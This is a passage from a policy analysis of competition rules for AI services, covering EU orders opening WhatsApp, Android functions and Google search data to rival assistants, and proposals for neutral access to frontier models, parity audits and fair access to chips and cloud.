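A licence on fair terms does little for a company whose product cannot connect to the platform it depends on. An AI assistant may have an excellent model and still be unable to answer a WhatsApp message or activate when a phone's owner speaks. In June and July 2026, the European Commission issued three decisions, already binding, that order Meta and Google to open interfaces, functions and data to rival AI companies.

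### Competitors, platforms and data

Horizontal interoperability connects competing products, as the 1996 Act required of American telephone networks. It weakens network effects because someone can join a small network and still reach everyone on the large one.

Vertical interoperability connects a platform with the products that run on it, as Enel wanted for its charging app on Android Auto. It limits self-preferencing, in which a platform treats its own products better than rivals' products that depend on it. Access to data gives a rival information it cannot collect at the same scale, such as what millions of people click on after a search.

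These differences decided which law the Commission could use over WhatsApp. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on gatekeepers, large platforms that the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and consumers. It imposes a horizontal duty on Meta to open WhatsApp to rival messaging services. An AI assistant is not a messaging service, and according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, none of the DMA's obligations properly fitted when Meta shut assistants out. The Commission instead used Article 102, the general ban on abusing a dominant position.

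### WhatsApp: a ban, a fee and an order

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through an API that Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI assistants soon used it too, including Luzia, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which arrived between April 2023 and April 2025 (Schrepel, 2026, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*). From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for their replies. On 15 October 2025, it changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Meta kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on the app.

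The Commission opened an investigation in December. On 4 March 2026 Meta agreed to let the assistants back in for a fee. According to Schrepel, each message would cost the assistants' makers between €0.0490 and €0.1323, depending on the country. A user who received ten messages a day would cost an assistant's maker about €15 to €40 a month, which is a lot for a service that many people use free. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors".

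On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp within five working days, free of charge and on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta must keep those terms until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. To issue an interim order, the Commission needs to show only that the conduct looks unlawful "at first sight" and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm to competition. Its previous interim order was in 2019.

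The Commission published its full reasoning in October. Meta had argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp. The Commission answered that access "does not need to be indispensable", because Meta had built the API for other companies. The Court of Justice had relaxed the *Bronner* conditions for that situation in the Android Auto case. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites that case. He also points out that in earlier disputes the Commission treated past supply to a customer as one factor within the refusal-to-supply test, but here used it as one reason not to apply the test. Steptoe expects the main investigation to depend on whether the API is indispensable, but under the Commission's reasoning it does not have to be.

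Meta also claimed that technical pressures justified the exclusion, but MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected this too. Scarce capacity is a weaker justification for Meta than it was for Anthropic, because the maker of an assistant does the heavy computing on its own servers and WhatsApp only has to carry the text, as it had done for years.

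The Commission treated the fee as "equivalent to a refusal to provide access" but did not decide what fee would be lawful. Schrepel says no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero.

The Commission dealt briefly with investment, reasoning that Meta had "already made the business and investment decision to grant access" and so could not argue that continued access would weaken its incentive to invest. This is persuasive for an API that Meta had opened to businesses of all sizes years earlier, but less so for a future platform, whose owner will know that once it lets others in, it may be unable to shut them out or start charging them.

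Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", in a statement quoted by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). This objection was only partly fair in June, when replies to users were free for every business, but it is stronger now. According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), the company began charging businesses for those replies again on 1 October but still charges AI providers such as OpenAI nothing in the countries the order covers.

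Letting Meta charge assistants the same price as other businesses, instead of requiring free access, would discourage it from setting a very high price, because it would lose customers such as bakeries. But an assistant sends far more messages per user than a bakery does, so a price that a bakery would barely notice could still drive out assistants, while Meta AI would pay only its own parent. A final decision will need some test of whether an assistant as efficient as Meta AI could afford the fee. Free access is a reasonable temporary measure while the Commission works that out, though three years is a long time for one.

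Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. Meta could cite a precedent from 2001, when the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health at an earlier stage of the dispute that produced the *IMS Health* ruling on intellectual property. Steptoe recounts that the court suspended the measures within months because it found the legal assessment open to serious doubt and the harm not irreparable, and that the Commission eventually withdrew them.

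Meta's terms permit general-purpose assistants only where a government requires Meta to admit them. Users in Brazil can reach these assistants, but Meta charges the providers a fee. Users in Türkiye have been able to reach them since October 2026, with no fee for providers.

Even this unusually fast procedure took six months from the opening of the investigation. Meta restored free access slightly earlier, on 13 May, while it discussed a settlement. By then the assistants had been excluded for almost two months and charged fees for two more. Luzia and ChatGPT could fall back on their own apps, but a startup in Windsurf's position would have needed an order much sooner.

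### Eleven Android functions

Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things on an Android phone that other assistants cannot. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services estimates that around 60% of European mobile users have Android devices. It describes 11 functions that matter for assistants, many of them available almost exclusively to Gemini. The DMA already required Google to share its phone functions with other developers free of charge, and in a decision of 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what that duty requires for these 11 functions.

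| Function | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open when the user presses it | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Wake when the user says a chosen word, even with the screen off | No |
| Centralised access to app data | Search, in one place, data that apps have agreed to share | Yes |
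| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
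| System-level on-device models | Use the Gemini Nano models already on the phone, as well as Google's services can | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the same hardware terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking | No |

The duty covers Android phones from every manufacturer, and rivals' access must work as well as Google's own. Google cannot make that access depend on the user choosing the rival as the phone's default assistant. If Google improves one of the functions for Gemini, it must offer the improvement to rivals at the same time, which addresses the kind of delay Windsurf complained about with Claude 4.

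Google must comply by the release of Android 18 or by 1 August 2027, whichever comes first. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own hotwords at once. That delay may be important, because simultaneous hotwords make multi-homing (using several suppliers at once) much easier. A person could ask one assistant for directions and another for help with an email without changing any settings.

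Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, defends acting before Google dominates AI services. European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to restrain Google's conduct in search, with little success, and Bruegel concludes that it is far better to stop market power from forming. This is a good argument for regulating assistants early, because the company that controls the phone's software can give its own assistant an advantage unrelated to the quality of the model. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, objected to the draft measures as "de facto public utility regulation" that would discourage innovation across Android. The final measures do resemble utility regulation, though Google can still design the functions and decide which new ones to build.

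A parity rule also has a loophole. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) points out that the easiest way for Google to treat everyone alike would be to withdraw Gemini's special functions from Europe. Apple was already keeping its new Siri AI out of the EU version of iOS 27 because it expected the Commission to find that the feature broke the rules. Google would normally lose customers to the iPhone if it withdrew functions. If Apple holds back as well, Google would lose far fewer, and Europeans would have equal access to a smaller set of features.

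### Is it safe to let other assistants in?

An assistant that can read the screen, search messages and operate a banking app could do great damage if its maker were dishonest or an attacker took control of it. Google argues that the measures bypass safeguards that device manufacturers usually vet, and that the Commission disregarded extensive evidence of harm to users (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). In its response to the draft measures, Apple (2026) warned of accidental or unauthorised audio recording, risks from giving assistants access to data and letting them act inside apps, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. Apple has an interest here because the same article of the DMA binds it, but the risks could still be real.

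The Commission's first protection is consent, which lets users choose which assistants to install and which functions each may use. Consent alone is weak protection because few people can judge whether an app is secure against hacking, and an assistant that reads a group chat exposes messages from friends who have not consented.

For the five functions marked "Yes" in the table, Google may therefore admit only assistants that meet objective privacy, security and integrity standards. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. From then on it must accept applications and assess each one within four weeks. Google may not add commercial conditions.

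This is close to what some critics wanted. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, proposed open access at the level of ordinary apps, and deep access only for products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The main difference is who runs the certification. In the Commission's scheme, both Google and independent bodies can certify assistants, but Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints whoever hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of serious and immediate harm to users.

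The five restricted functions are also among the most valuable to a competitor, because they cover most of what an assistant can learn about its user and everything it can do in other apps. Some of the conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which a regulator cannot test the way it can test whether an interface works. In a 2025 decision about Apple, the Commission had held that a gatekeeper may not choose which third parties benefit from interoperability. According to Wolters Kluwer, the more likely explanation for the change is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the headphones and watches in Apple's case.

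That would be a sensible reason to screen assistants, but not to have Google do the screening. Gemini presents many of the same dangers, and an outside body could apply one standard to all assistants, including Gemini. The certification scheme also does not match the objections very well. Audio capture was the first risk in Apple's list, but live access to the microphone and camera is not among the five functions. Rivals get that access under the same consent rules as Google.

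### Google's search data

The companion decision concerns search data. Google handles more than 90% of European searches and uses data on what people type and click to improve its results, which attracts more searches. The DMA requires Google to share this data with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Google's first offer attracted no meaningful interest. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data, Google removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and refused to supply the data to AI chatbots.

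Chatbots that search the web now qualify to receive search data. An applicant must have offered a search service in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It must also have averaged 50,000 monthly EU users over the past year. It must not be under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious security risks, and it must pass an independent audit before it receives the data and every year afterwards. Well-funded labs can meet these conditions, but a company less than two years old that has raised only €5 million cannot, even if its search tool is good.

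Google must hand over queries, the language and type of device, the links that users saw and clicked, and the position of each result, but not its algorithms. Chatbot providers may use the data to find better web pages for their answers, but not to train a general-purpose model or to copy Google's results systematically. Each recipient can get the data for up to five years, with a delay of at least seven days after each search. These limits give recipients a reason to build their own search technology.

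Google has to anonymise the records before it shares them:

1. It removes usernames, IP addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link one person's searches together.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, passwords and street addresses.
3. It generalises details and removes records until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. For 95% of users the group has at least 29,000.

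Contracts then forbid recipients to identify anyone or combine the data with other sources. Siddiqui reports that Google still claims sharing with unfamiliar companies endangers privacy, trade secrets and national security. The privacy objection deserves the most weight, because no one can take back leaked data. But the safeguards also make the data less useful to competitors. A small search engine already sees plenty of common queries and needs the most help with rare ones, so the data's value will depend largely on how much the second step deletes.

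Here the Commission fixed a pricing formula in advance, whereas courts had to work out what "reasonable" meant after the fact for Motorola and Optis. Google can recover the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the capital this takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared system costs €12 million to set up and €6 million a year to run, and that six search engines apply in the first six months. Connecting each engine costs another €0.5 million, and serving it costs €0.5 million a year. Each engine then pays €0.5 million + €12 million/6 = €2.5 million at the start and €0.5 million + €6 million/6 = €1.5 million a year, before the return on capital. If twelve engines take the data in a later year, each engine's yearly payment falls to €1 million.

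The formula normally leaves out the cost of collecting the data, since Google collects it anyway for its own business. Google may add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient's search engine is large enough for gatekeeper status, but never for small and medium-sized firms. Recipients pay less than they would under forward-looking cost, the American telephone standard, which would also have paid Google for collection. Excluding that cost is easier to justify for data than for AI models, whose makers have to recover the cost of creating them from customers.

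Google must finish the dataset by November 2026 and begin sharing it in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission wrote both Google decisions in less than six months. But Google has had to comply with the DMA since March 2024, so a rule that was supposed to apply automatically will have taken nearly three years to produce usable data.

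### The American search remedies

An American court ordered a similar remedy. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some data with "qualified competitors", which can include AI companies. These competitors must meet security standards, show that they plan to invest and compete in search, and pose no risk to national security.

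Unlike the European decision, the American order covers part of Google's search index, its catalogue of web pages. It also lets competitors buy finished search results from Google for a limited time. A chatbot company could therefore offer decent search at once and improve its own technology later, while in Europe it would get only the underlying data. Mehta also barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome and Gemini, so a phone maker can install a rival assistant alongside Google's.

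Google appealed in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed the next month. The American remedies depend on a finding that Google broke the law, so Google can undo them by getting that finding overturned. In Europe, the duty to share comes from the statute. Google can challenge the Commission's decision in court, but a win would remove only the detailed instructions, and the duty would remain.

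### Open protocols as a voluntary alternative

Companies sometimes make their products work together without an order or litigation. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A toolmaker can write one connection and use it with every model that supports the protocol, which makes it easier to switch between models. In April 2025, Google published Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now hosts both protocols.

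But a protocol specifies how two products communicate, and the disputes over WhatsApp and Windsurf were about whether the owner would allow them to. WhatsApp's API was working for ChatGPT on the day Meta banned the chatbot. Anthropic cut off Windsurf about six months after publishing its protocol. A protocol also cannot wake a sleeping phone or keep an app running in the background, because only the maker of the operating system can grant those powers. Companies also have the least reason to adopt an open protocol where they benefit most from keeping their products closed.

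Protocols could still make an order easier to enforce. Wolters Kluwer complains that the final Android measures replaced several explicit requirements to provide APIs with requirements about results, which the Commission can check only by testing how each assistant behaves. If Google had to offer the functions through a published protocol and run Gemini through it too, any developer could compare its own access with Gemini's and report any difference.

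## Proposals for neutral access to frontier models

The European orders against Meta and Google open messaging, phones and search data to rival AI companies but do not require any lab to sell access to a frontier model. The Digital Markets Act is unlikely to require this soon, because the Commission chose not to extend it to generative AI services, as Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026. The most detailed proposals for requiring access come from university researchers. Narechania and Sitaraman suggested which parts of utility law to borrow, Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a statute, and Besanson and Celani designed a system of audits.

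### Borrowing from utility law

Narechania and Sitaraman review the tools American law has used to regulate railways, telephone networks and power companies, and ask where each would fit in the AI supply chain. The most drastic is structural separation. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so that they would have no freight of their own to favour. Narechania and Sitaraman would use this tool mainly to separate cloud computing from the layers above it.

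One proposal would apply equal-access rules like those for common carriers to models and their APIs. A lab would also have to publish its prices and treat its own products the same as everyone else's, and regulators could set the prices.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to equal access for preventing self-preferencing, because equal access is harder to police. But equal access is still useful alongside separation, since a lab with no products of its own can favour some customers over others.

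The article's other ideas would change the market itself. If every lab used a common API, a developer could move an application from OpenAI's model to Google's with little rewriting. Competitors could also train a shared model by federated learning, in which each application keeps its users' data and contributes only what the model learns from it. A lab with a popular application can improve its model by studying how people use it, and federated learning would address this advantage, while equal access would not. Users might also govern a model as a cooperative. The last two ideas are only sketches, and the article includes little about who would pay to train such models.

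### A draft statute

Ramzanali and Rajan turned the equal-access idea into legislative text. Their general rule, adapted from the Communications Act of 1934, forbids "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers" of a model. It covers prices, discounts, free trials, speed, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can get. It applies whether or not the provider owns, has invested in or partners with the customer.

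The draft then bans five specific practices. A provider may not:

- bundle access to a model with a product that is not needed to supply the model
- favour affiliated companies when computing capacity or another resource is scarce
- charge a customer for switching to another model or for using several at once
- use confidential business information from a customer's application to compete with it
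- make access to its products depend on any of these practices.

A provider must also publish its prices and discounts, its reasons for denying service and its rules for deciding whose requests come first. Publishing discounts would show a small toolmaker what its larger competitors pay. But three companies receive almost all business spending on model APIs, and public discounts could help them match one another's prices.

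The draft lets a provider refuse customers controlled by a foreign adversary and those on American sanctions or national security lists. A provider may also sell several levels of service but must treat customers alike within each level, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. A lab could tailor a level to a favoured customer, as it could with volume discounts, so a regulator would also have to examine how the levels differ.

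Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf under their rule. They are probably right, but the draft does not define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could have argued that a startup about to join OpenAI was in a different situation from Cursor.

A harder case arose in January 2026, when Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. xAI, which develops Grok, was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic. The draft covers discrimination "directly or indirectly", which seems to include this restriction, but a court would have to decide whether it is unreasonable for a lab to refuse to help a competitor. Congress could settle both cases by stating whether a link to a competitor is a good reason to treat a customer differently.

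Other parts of the draft are probably broader than its drafters intended. It defines a foundation model as an AI component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which would cover a spam filter as well as Claude. The draft sets no size threshold, so a two-person startup would owe the same duties as OpenAI. Read literally, the ban on bundles might stop Anthropic from selling a subscription that includes both Claude and Claude Code. That would come close to structural separation, although Ramzanali and Wheeler accept that model companies may build applications.

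The rule on scarce capacity might also not cover Claude Code, because it forbids favouring an affiliated "person", meaning an individual or an organisation, and Claude Code is an in-house product. This looks like an oversight, since the paper says elsewhere that neutrality should cover a provider's own uses. The security exception contains a similar drafting error. As worded, it says that providers need not protect against fraud and attacks, when it was presumably meant to let them refuse service to protect against these threats.

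Better drafting would fix all of this, and Ramzanali and Rajan offer the text only as a sample. They leave open the harder question of enforcement. Congress could assign enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, and could also let states and private companies sue.

### Audits for gatekeepers

Besanson and Celani have more to say about enforcement. They call their proposal Neutral Inference, after the industry's word for running a trained model to answer requests. It would apply only to providers that regulators had found to be gatekeepers, and those providers would have three duties:

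1. **Parity of service.** A provider may not give its own products materially better service than similar outside customers get, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
2. **Auditable routing.** If the provider's model chooses among outside tools and services, the provider must keep records of how it chose.
3. **FRAND-style terms.** Similar buyers must get non-discriminatory terms, with a fast way to resolve disputes.

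The routing duty protects companies that may never buy access to a model. When someone asks an assistant to book a hotel, for example, the assistant may choose among several booking services. The duty would require the provider to record which services were eligible, which one the assistant chose and whether a commercial deal affected the choice, but not to disclose the model's reasoning. Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal has no equivalent clause. Favouritism in routing may become more important as assistants do more of people's shopping.

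A record of the choice does not show whether it was a good one. In a later paper, Besanson also proposes forbidding providers from systematically steering requests to their own services when an outside service is objectively better. He concedes that measuring quality independently is difficult. The paper adds a fourth duty, for models that a lab offers only to selected customers.

Besanson and Celani propose that auditors run standard tests at regular intervals. A regulator could impose interim measures as soon as a test revealed discrimination, with fines tied to the provider's income from running models. This would be much faster than a lawsuit, and it suits the harm they expect, a series of small, persistent degradations rather than an open refusal like the one Windsurf faced. They cite economic research suggesting that a platform may do best by keeping its rivals "living but not thriving",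 because it benefits from the variety they bring.

### When degrading a rival's service pays

Besanson built a mathematical model of this temptation. One provider sells access to its AI model and also has its own application, which competes with several identical rivals that buy access. The provider chooses the quality of service for its own application and for the rivals, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality covers things like speed, reliability and features. The gap between the provider's quality and the rivals' is:

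Gap = (1/γ) × {α·m·S·[(1 − S) + s] − p·ρ·η/q}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that depends on the AI service | 0.6 |
| m | Provider's profit margin on its own application | 1.43 |
| S | Market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Price of API access | 0.2 or 0.1 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market | 0.5 |
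| η | Percentage rise in entry when rivals' service quality rises by 1% | 1 |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive | 0.5 |
| γ | How steeply the cost of providing quality rises | 1 |

The first part of the formula measures what the provider gains from the gap in service, because better service for its own application attracts users and worse service for a rival drives some of that rival's users to the provider. The second part, p·ρ·η/q, measures the API income the provider loses because worse service discourages rivals from entering.

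With the values in the table, the first part is 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.206. At an API price of 0.2, the second part is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 0.2, so the gap is about 0.006. If a regulator halves the price to 0.1, the second part falls to 0.1 and the gap grows to about 0.106. The provider earns less from each rival, so it has less to lose by treating rivals badly. A price cap without a check on quality can therefore make the degradation worse, as in the telephone example.

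These figures hold market shares, entry and the rivals' quality fixed. The paper's appendix derives the same formula, but it also shows that the provider chooses q so that γq² + α·m·S·s·q = p·ρ·η. With the values above, the provider would not choose q = 0.5. The table compares the simple calculation with the quality levels the provider would choose, still holding market shares and entry fixed.

| API price | Gap if q stays at 0.5 | Rivals' quality, if the provider chooses it | Provider's own quality | Resulting gap |
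|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.21 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.156 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

A negative gap means that rivals get better service than the provider's own application, which Besanson considers implausible when both share the same infrastructure. A more realistic reading is that the provider serves everyone equally until the price falls below about 0.07, then favours itself. The warning about price caps still holds, but a moderate cap would not cause discrimination in this example. A lower price might also attract more rivals, which would raise ρ and offset some of the effect.

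The model is better at showing the direction of the incentives than their strength. Besanson puts the gap at about 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI. He describes these as comparative assessments of risk, not estimates, but his formula cannot produce them from the inputs he lists. With his figures for Google (α = 0.80, m = 0.40 and twenty rivals), the gap could not exceed about 0.08 even if API access were free. With his figures for OpenAI, it could not exceed 0.19 with any number of rivals.

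### How an auditor would test for parity

The basic method is to send matched requests. An auditor submits the same prompt, with the same files and tools, through the lab's own product and its public API at the same time of day. The auditor repeats this thousands of times across different regions, levels of service and volumes of use. Besanson would continue the tests for months, so that auditors do not mistake a temporary shortage for a policy.

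Average delays can hide a lot, so the auditor compares percentiles. The 95th percentile is the time within which the lab answers 95% of requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week of tests on a coding agent gives these results:

| Measure | Lab's own agent | Same requests through the API | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay | 0.80 seconds | 0.82 seconds | 2.5% |
| 95th percentile of delay | 2.0 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 25% |
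| 99th percentile of delay | 4.0 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 50% |
| Requests that end in an error | 0.50% | 0.52% | 4% |
| Requests refused because of a usage limit | 1.0% | 1.3% | 30% |

The median suggests equal treatment, but both measures of slow responses and the refusals exceed the 15% threshold that Besanson and Celani propose. Slow responses matter a great deal to a coding agent, which may send the model dozens of requests to complete one task. If it sends 50 and delays occur at random, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one response in the slowest 1%.

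Refusal rates alone can miss differences in usage limits, because an independent tool may slow its requests to stay within its limit and never receive a refusal. An auditor should therefore also raise the volume of requests from both the independent tool and the lab's own agent until the lab starts to refuse them, and compare the two limits. The same tests could show whether the lab's agent can give the model longer documents or use tools that the API does not offer.

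Two matched requests are never quite identical, because a lab's own product may add hidden instructions, search for extra information or reuse stored answers. The auditor must decide in advance which of these are legitimate features and which are privileges that outsiders should also have. Besanson, for example, would make the hidden instructions equivalent in both requests but count special access to tools as possible discrimination.

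A lab might also recognise the auditor's accounts and give them unusually good service, so a regulator should check the results against the lab's server records.

Such audits would be useful because there is so little public evidence. In April 2026 Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than outside tools. Around that time, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was diverting computing capacity to newer models. Anthropic denied doing this deliberately. A long series of matched tests could have shown whether the model had slowed down and whether Anthropic's own products had slowed with it.

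### Several suppliers, easy switching and open weights

Opponents of a neutrality duty say that customers can already protect themselves by multi-homing, which means using models from several labs. Windsurf's successor offers more than twenty models from several companies. A toolmaker can use software that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest or fastest. If one lab's service deteriorates, the toolmaker can move its business within hours and keep its users, while the lab loses its payments.

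Besanson accepts much of this. His model has only one provider, and he says its results apply less where customers can switch easily. In the example above, easier switching would mean a higher η, which measures customers' readiness to leave. If η is 2 instead of 1, the gap at a price of 0.1 returns to 0.006 (with q fixed), so doubling η cancels the effect of halving the price.

Switching is harder for a product built around one model. Windsurf could offer Gemini instead, but it could not take its customised version of Claude to Google. Using several suppliers, known as multi-homing, can thus keep a company in business without protecting it from serious harm. OpenAI and Google, the main alternatives to Anthropic, also sell coding agents and have a similar motive to favour them. Competition for a toolmaker's business restrains all three, but less than it would restrain suppliers without their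 own coding agents.

Open-weight models offer stronger protection against being cut off, since a lab cannot take back a model that a customer has downloaded. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that they will do much for competition, however:

- Models are open to different degrees, and some licences forbid using a model to compete with its owner.
- Most customers need a cloud provider to run the model, and a few large companies control the cloud.
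- Those companies can promote their own models, or build on open work as Amazon did when it based a commercial database service on MongoDB.
- A large company can release open software to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android.

In 2024 the article warned that open models might quickly fall behind those of integrated companies, but by late 2026 open models handled most of the tokens on the routing services Vercel and OpenRouter. Toolmakers that use open models do depend on cloud companies, but they can choose among several that run the same model, whereas only Anthropic and the companies it authorises can run Claude. Open models' small share of spending is a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that they cannot yet replace closed models for the hardest tasks.

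The availability of alternatives is a good argument against setting API prices and against imposing every duty on every lab, but a much weaker one against rules that make switching possible. Ramzanali and Rajan would ban fees for using several models, and Besanson would ban retaliation against customers who do so. These rules place almost no burden on an honest lab. Oddly, neither proposal requires a lab to give notice before it cuts off a customer.

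### Investment and product quality

The objection that forced sharing discourages investment also applies to parity of service. For example, a lab might have to delay a new feature in its coding agent until it could offer the feature through the API. Neither proposal would stop a lab from closing its API to escape the duty.

Besanson concedes that perfect equality would be a mistake if it discouraged investment. He would tolerate some difference between the service a lab gives itself and the service it gives customers, and suggests 10% to 15%, though he says this range does not follow from his model. He also estimates that neutrality rules could bring a net benefit of $40–55 billion a year. This estimate does little to answer the investment objection, because he assumes that lost innovation would cancel only 10–20% of the gains. The gains also rest largely on assumptions. For OpenAI, the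 central estimate of $16 billion is roughly ChatGPT's 900 million users multiplied by an assumed loss of $18 each.

How much a parity requirement would discourage investment depends on how much labs favour themselves now. If they already treat outside customers equally, it would cost them little beyond the audits, but it would also do little except deter future abuse. If they earn a lot by degrading rivals' service, it would cost them more, but that income comes from weakening competitors and is a poor reward for innovation. Regular audits could also seriously burden small labs, which is a reason to exempt them.

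Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, examined how other policies affect the quality of AI products. In their model, a provider charges two competing firms for fine-tuning (training its model further on a firm's own data) and for running the result. Each firm chooses how much data to use, which determines the quality of its product, and then sets its price. Customers respond to both. Demand for the first firm's product is:

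d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θₚ(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices and q₁ and q₂ are their products' quality. The terms θₚ and θ_q measure how strongly customers respond to differences in price and quality. A government can raise θₚ by making prices easier to compare, and θ_q by punishing false claims about what a product can do.

In this model, more competition on quality always benefits consumers, but more competition on price can hurt them. When prices fall, a firm earns less from each customer that a better product would attract, so it spends less on fine-tuning. The provider responds by making fine-tuning cheaper, which pushes quality back up. Which effect is stronger depends on costs. Price competition helps consumers only if c_F + 2c_V is above a certain threshold, where c_F reflects the provider's computing costs for fine-tuning and c_V the firms' costs of preparing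 data. Computing subsidies are worth their cost only when c_F + 2c_V is low. As computing becomes cheaper, promoting price competition may therefore stop helping consumers, while subsidies may become worthwhile.

Qian and colleagues did not test a neutrality duty, and the provider they study has no application of its own, so it has no motive to exclude anyone. But their results are another reason to concentrate on quality instead of cheap access. They also show that protecting consumers differs from protecting startups, because more competition on quality raises the provider's profits and lowers the profits of the firms that build on its model.

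### From proposal to law

Ramzanali and Rajan identify four ways to achieve neutrality. Congress could pass a statute, the FTC could write a rule against unfair methods of competition, courts could order neutrality as a remedy in antitrust cases, or the labs could adopt it voluntarily. They prefer a statute because an FTC rule would almost certainly be challenged in court, antitrust remedies would bind one company at a time, and labs have little reason to restrain themselves without political pressure.

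Congress does not appear to have taken up the idea of neutral access. In March 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it would make developers of certain large models disclose how they train and evaluate them, what the models are for, and their limitations and risks. It would not entitle toolmakers to use the models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* lists an earlier bill, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025, which deals with government purchases of cloud services and foundation models. A large buyer like the Defense Department can demand fair terms in its contracts, but a procurement bill would not give most commercial customers a general right to equal treatment.

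States could require neutral access on their own, as California did for internet service with its 2018 net neutrality law. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models. If the final wording covers rules about access as well as safety, states would lose the power to require neutrality before any had tried it.

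## Proposals for fair access to chips and cloud computing

A neutrality rule for frontier models would protect companies that buy from the labs, but not the labs, which depend on a handful of suppliers for chips and data centres. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), one company has more than 80% of the world market at each of three stages of the supply chain. ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC manufactures the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have more than 60% of the cloud computing market. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, think these three companies win an even larger share of AI developers' business.

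An access duty is harder to design for computing power than for a model, because a cloud company cannot copy a GPU the way a lab can copy its model. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in early 2025 that the supply of AI chips had failed to keep up with demand for three years. In such a shortage, the duty needs a rationing rule from the start.

### How a full pipeline shares its space

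Oil pipelines have had to share limited capacity among shippers since they became common carriers in 1906, when independent producers depended on pipelines that Standard Oil owned. A pipeline cannot turn away a new shipper just because it is full. It has to cut existing shippers' volumes to make room, under rules set out in its published tariff. Pro rata sharing gives every shipper the same fraction of what it requested. History-based sharing divides the space according to past shipments, often with about a tenth set aside for new shippers.

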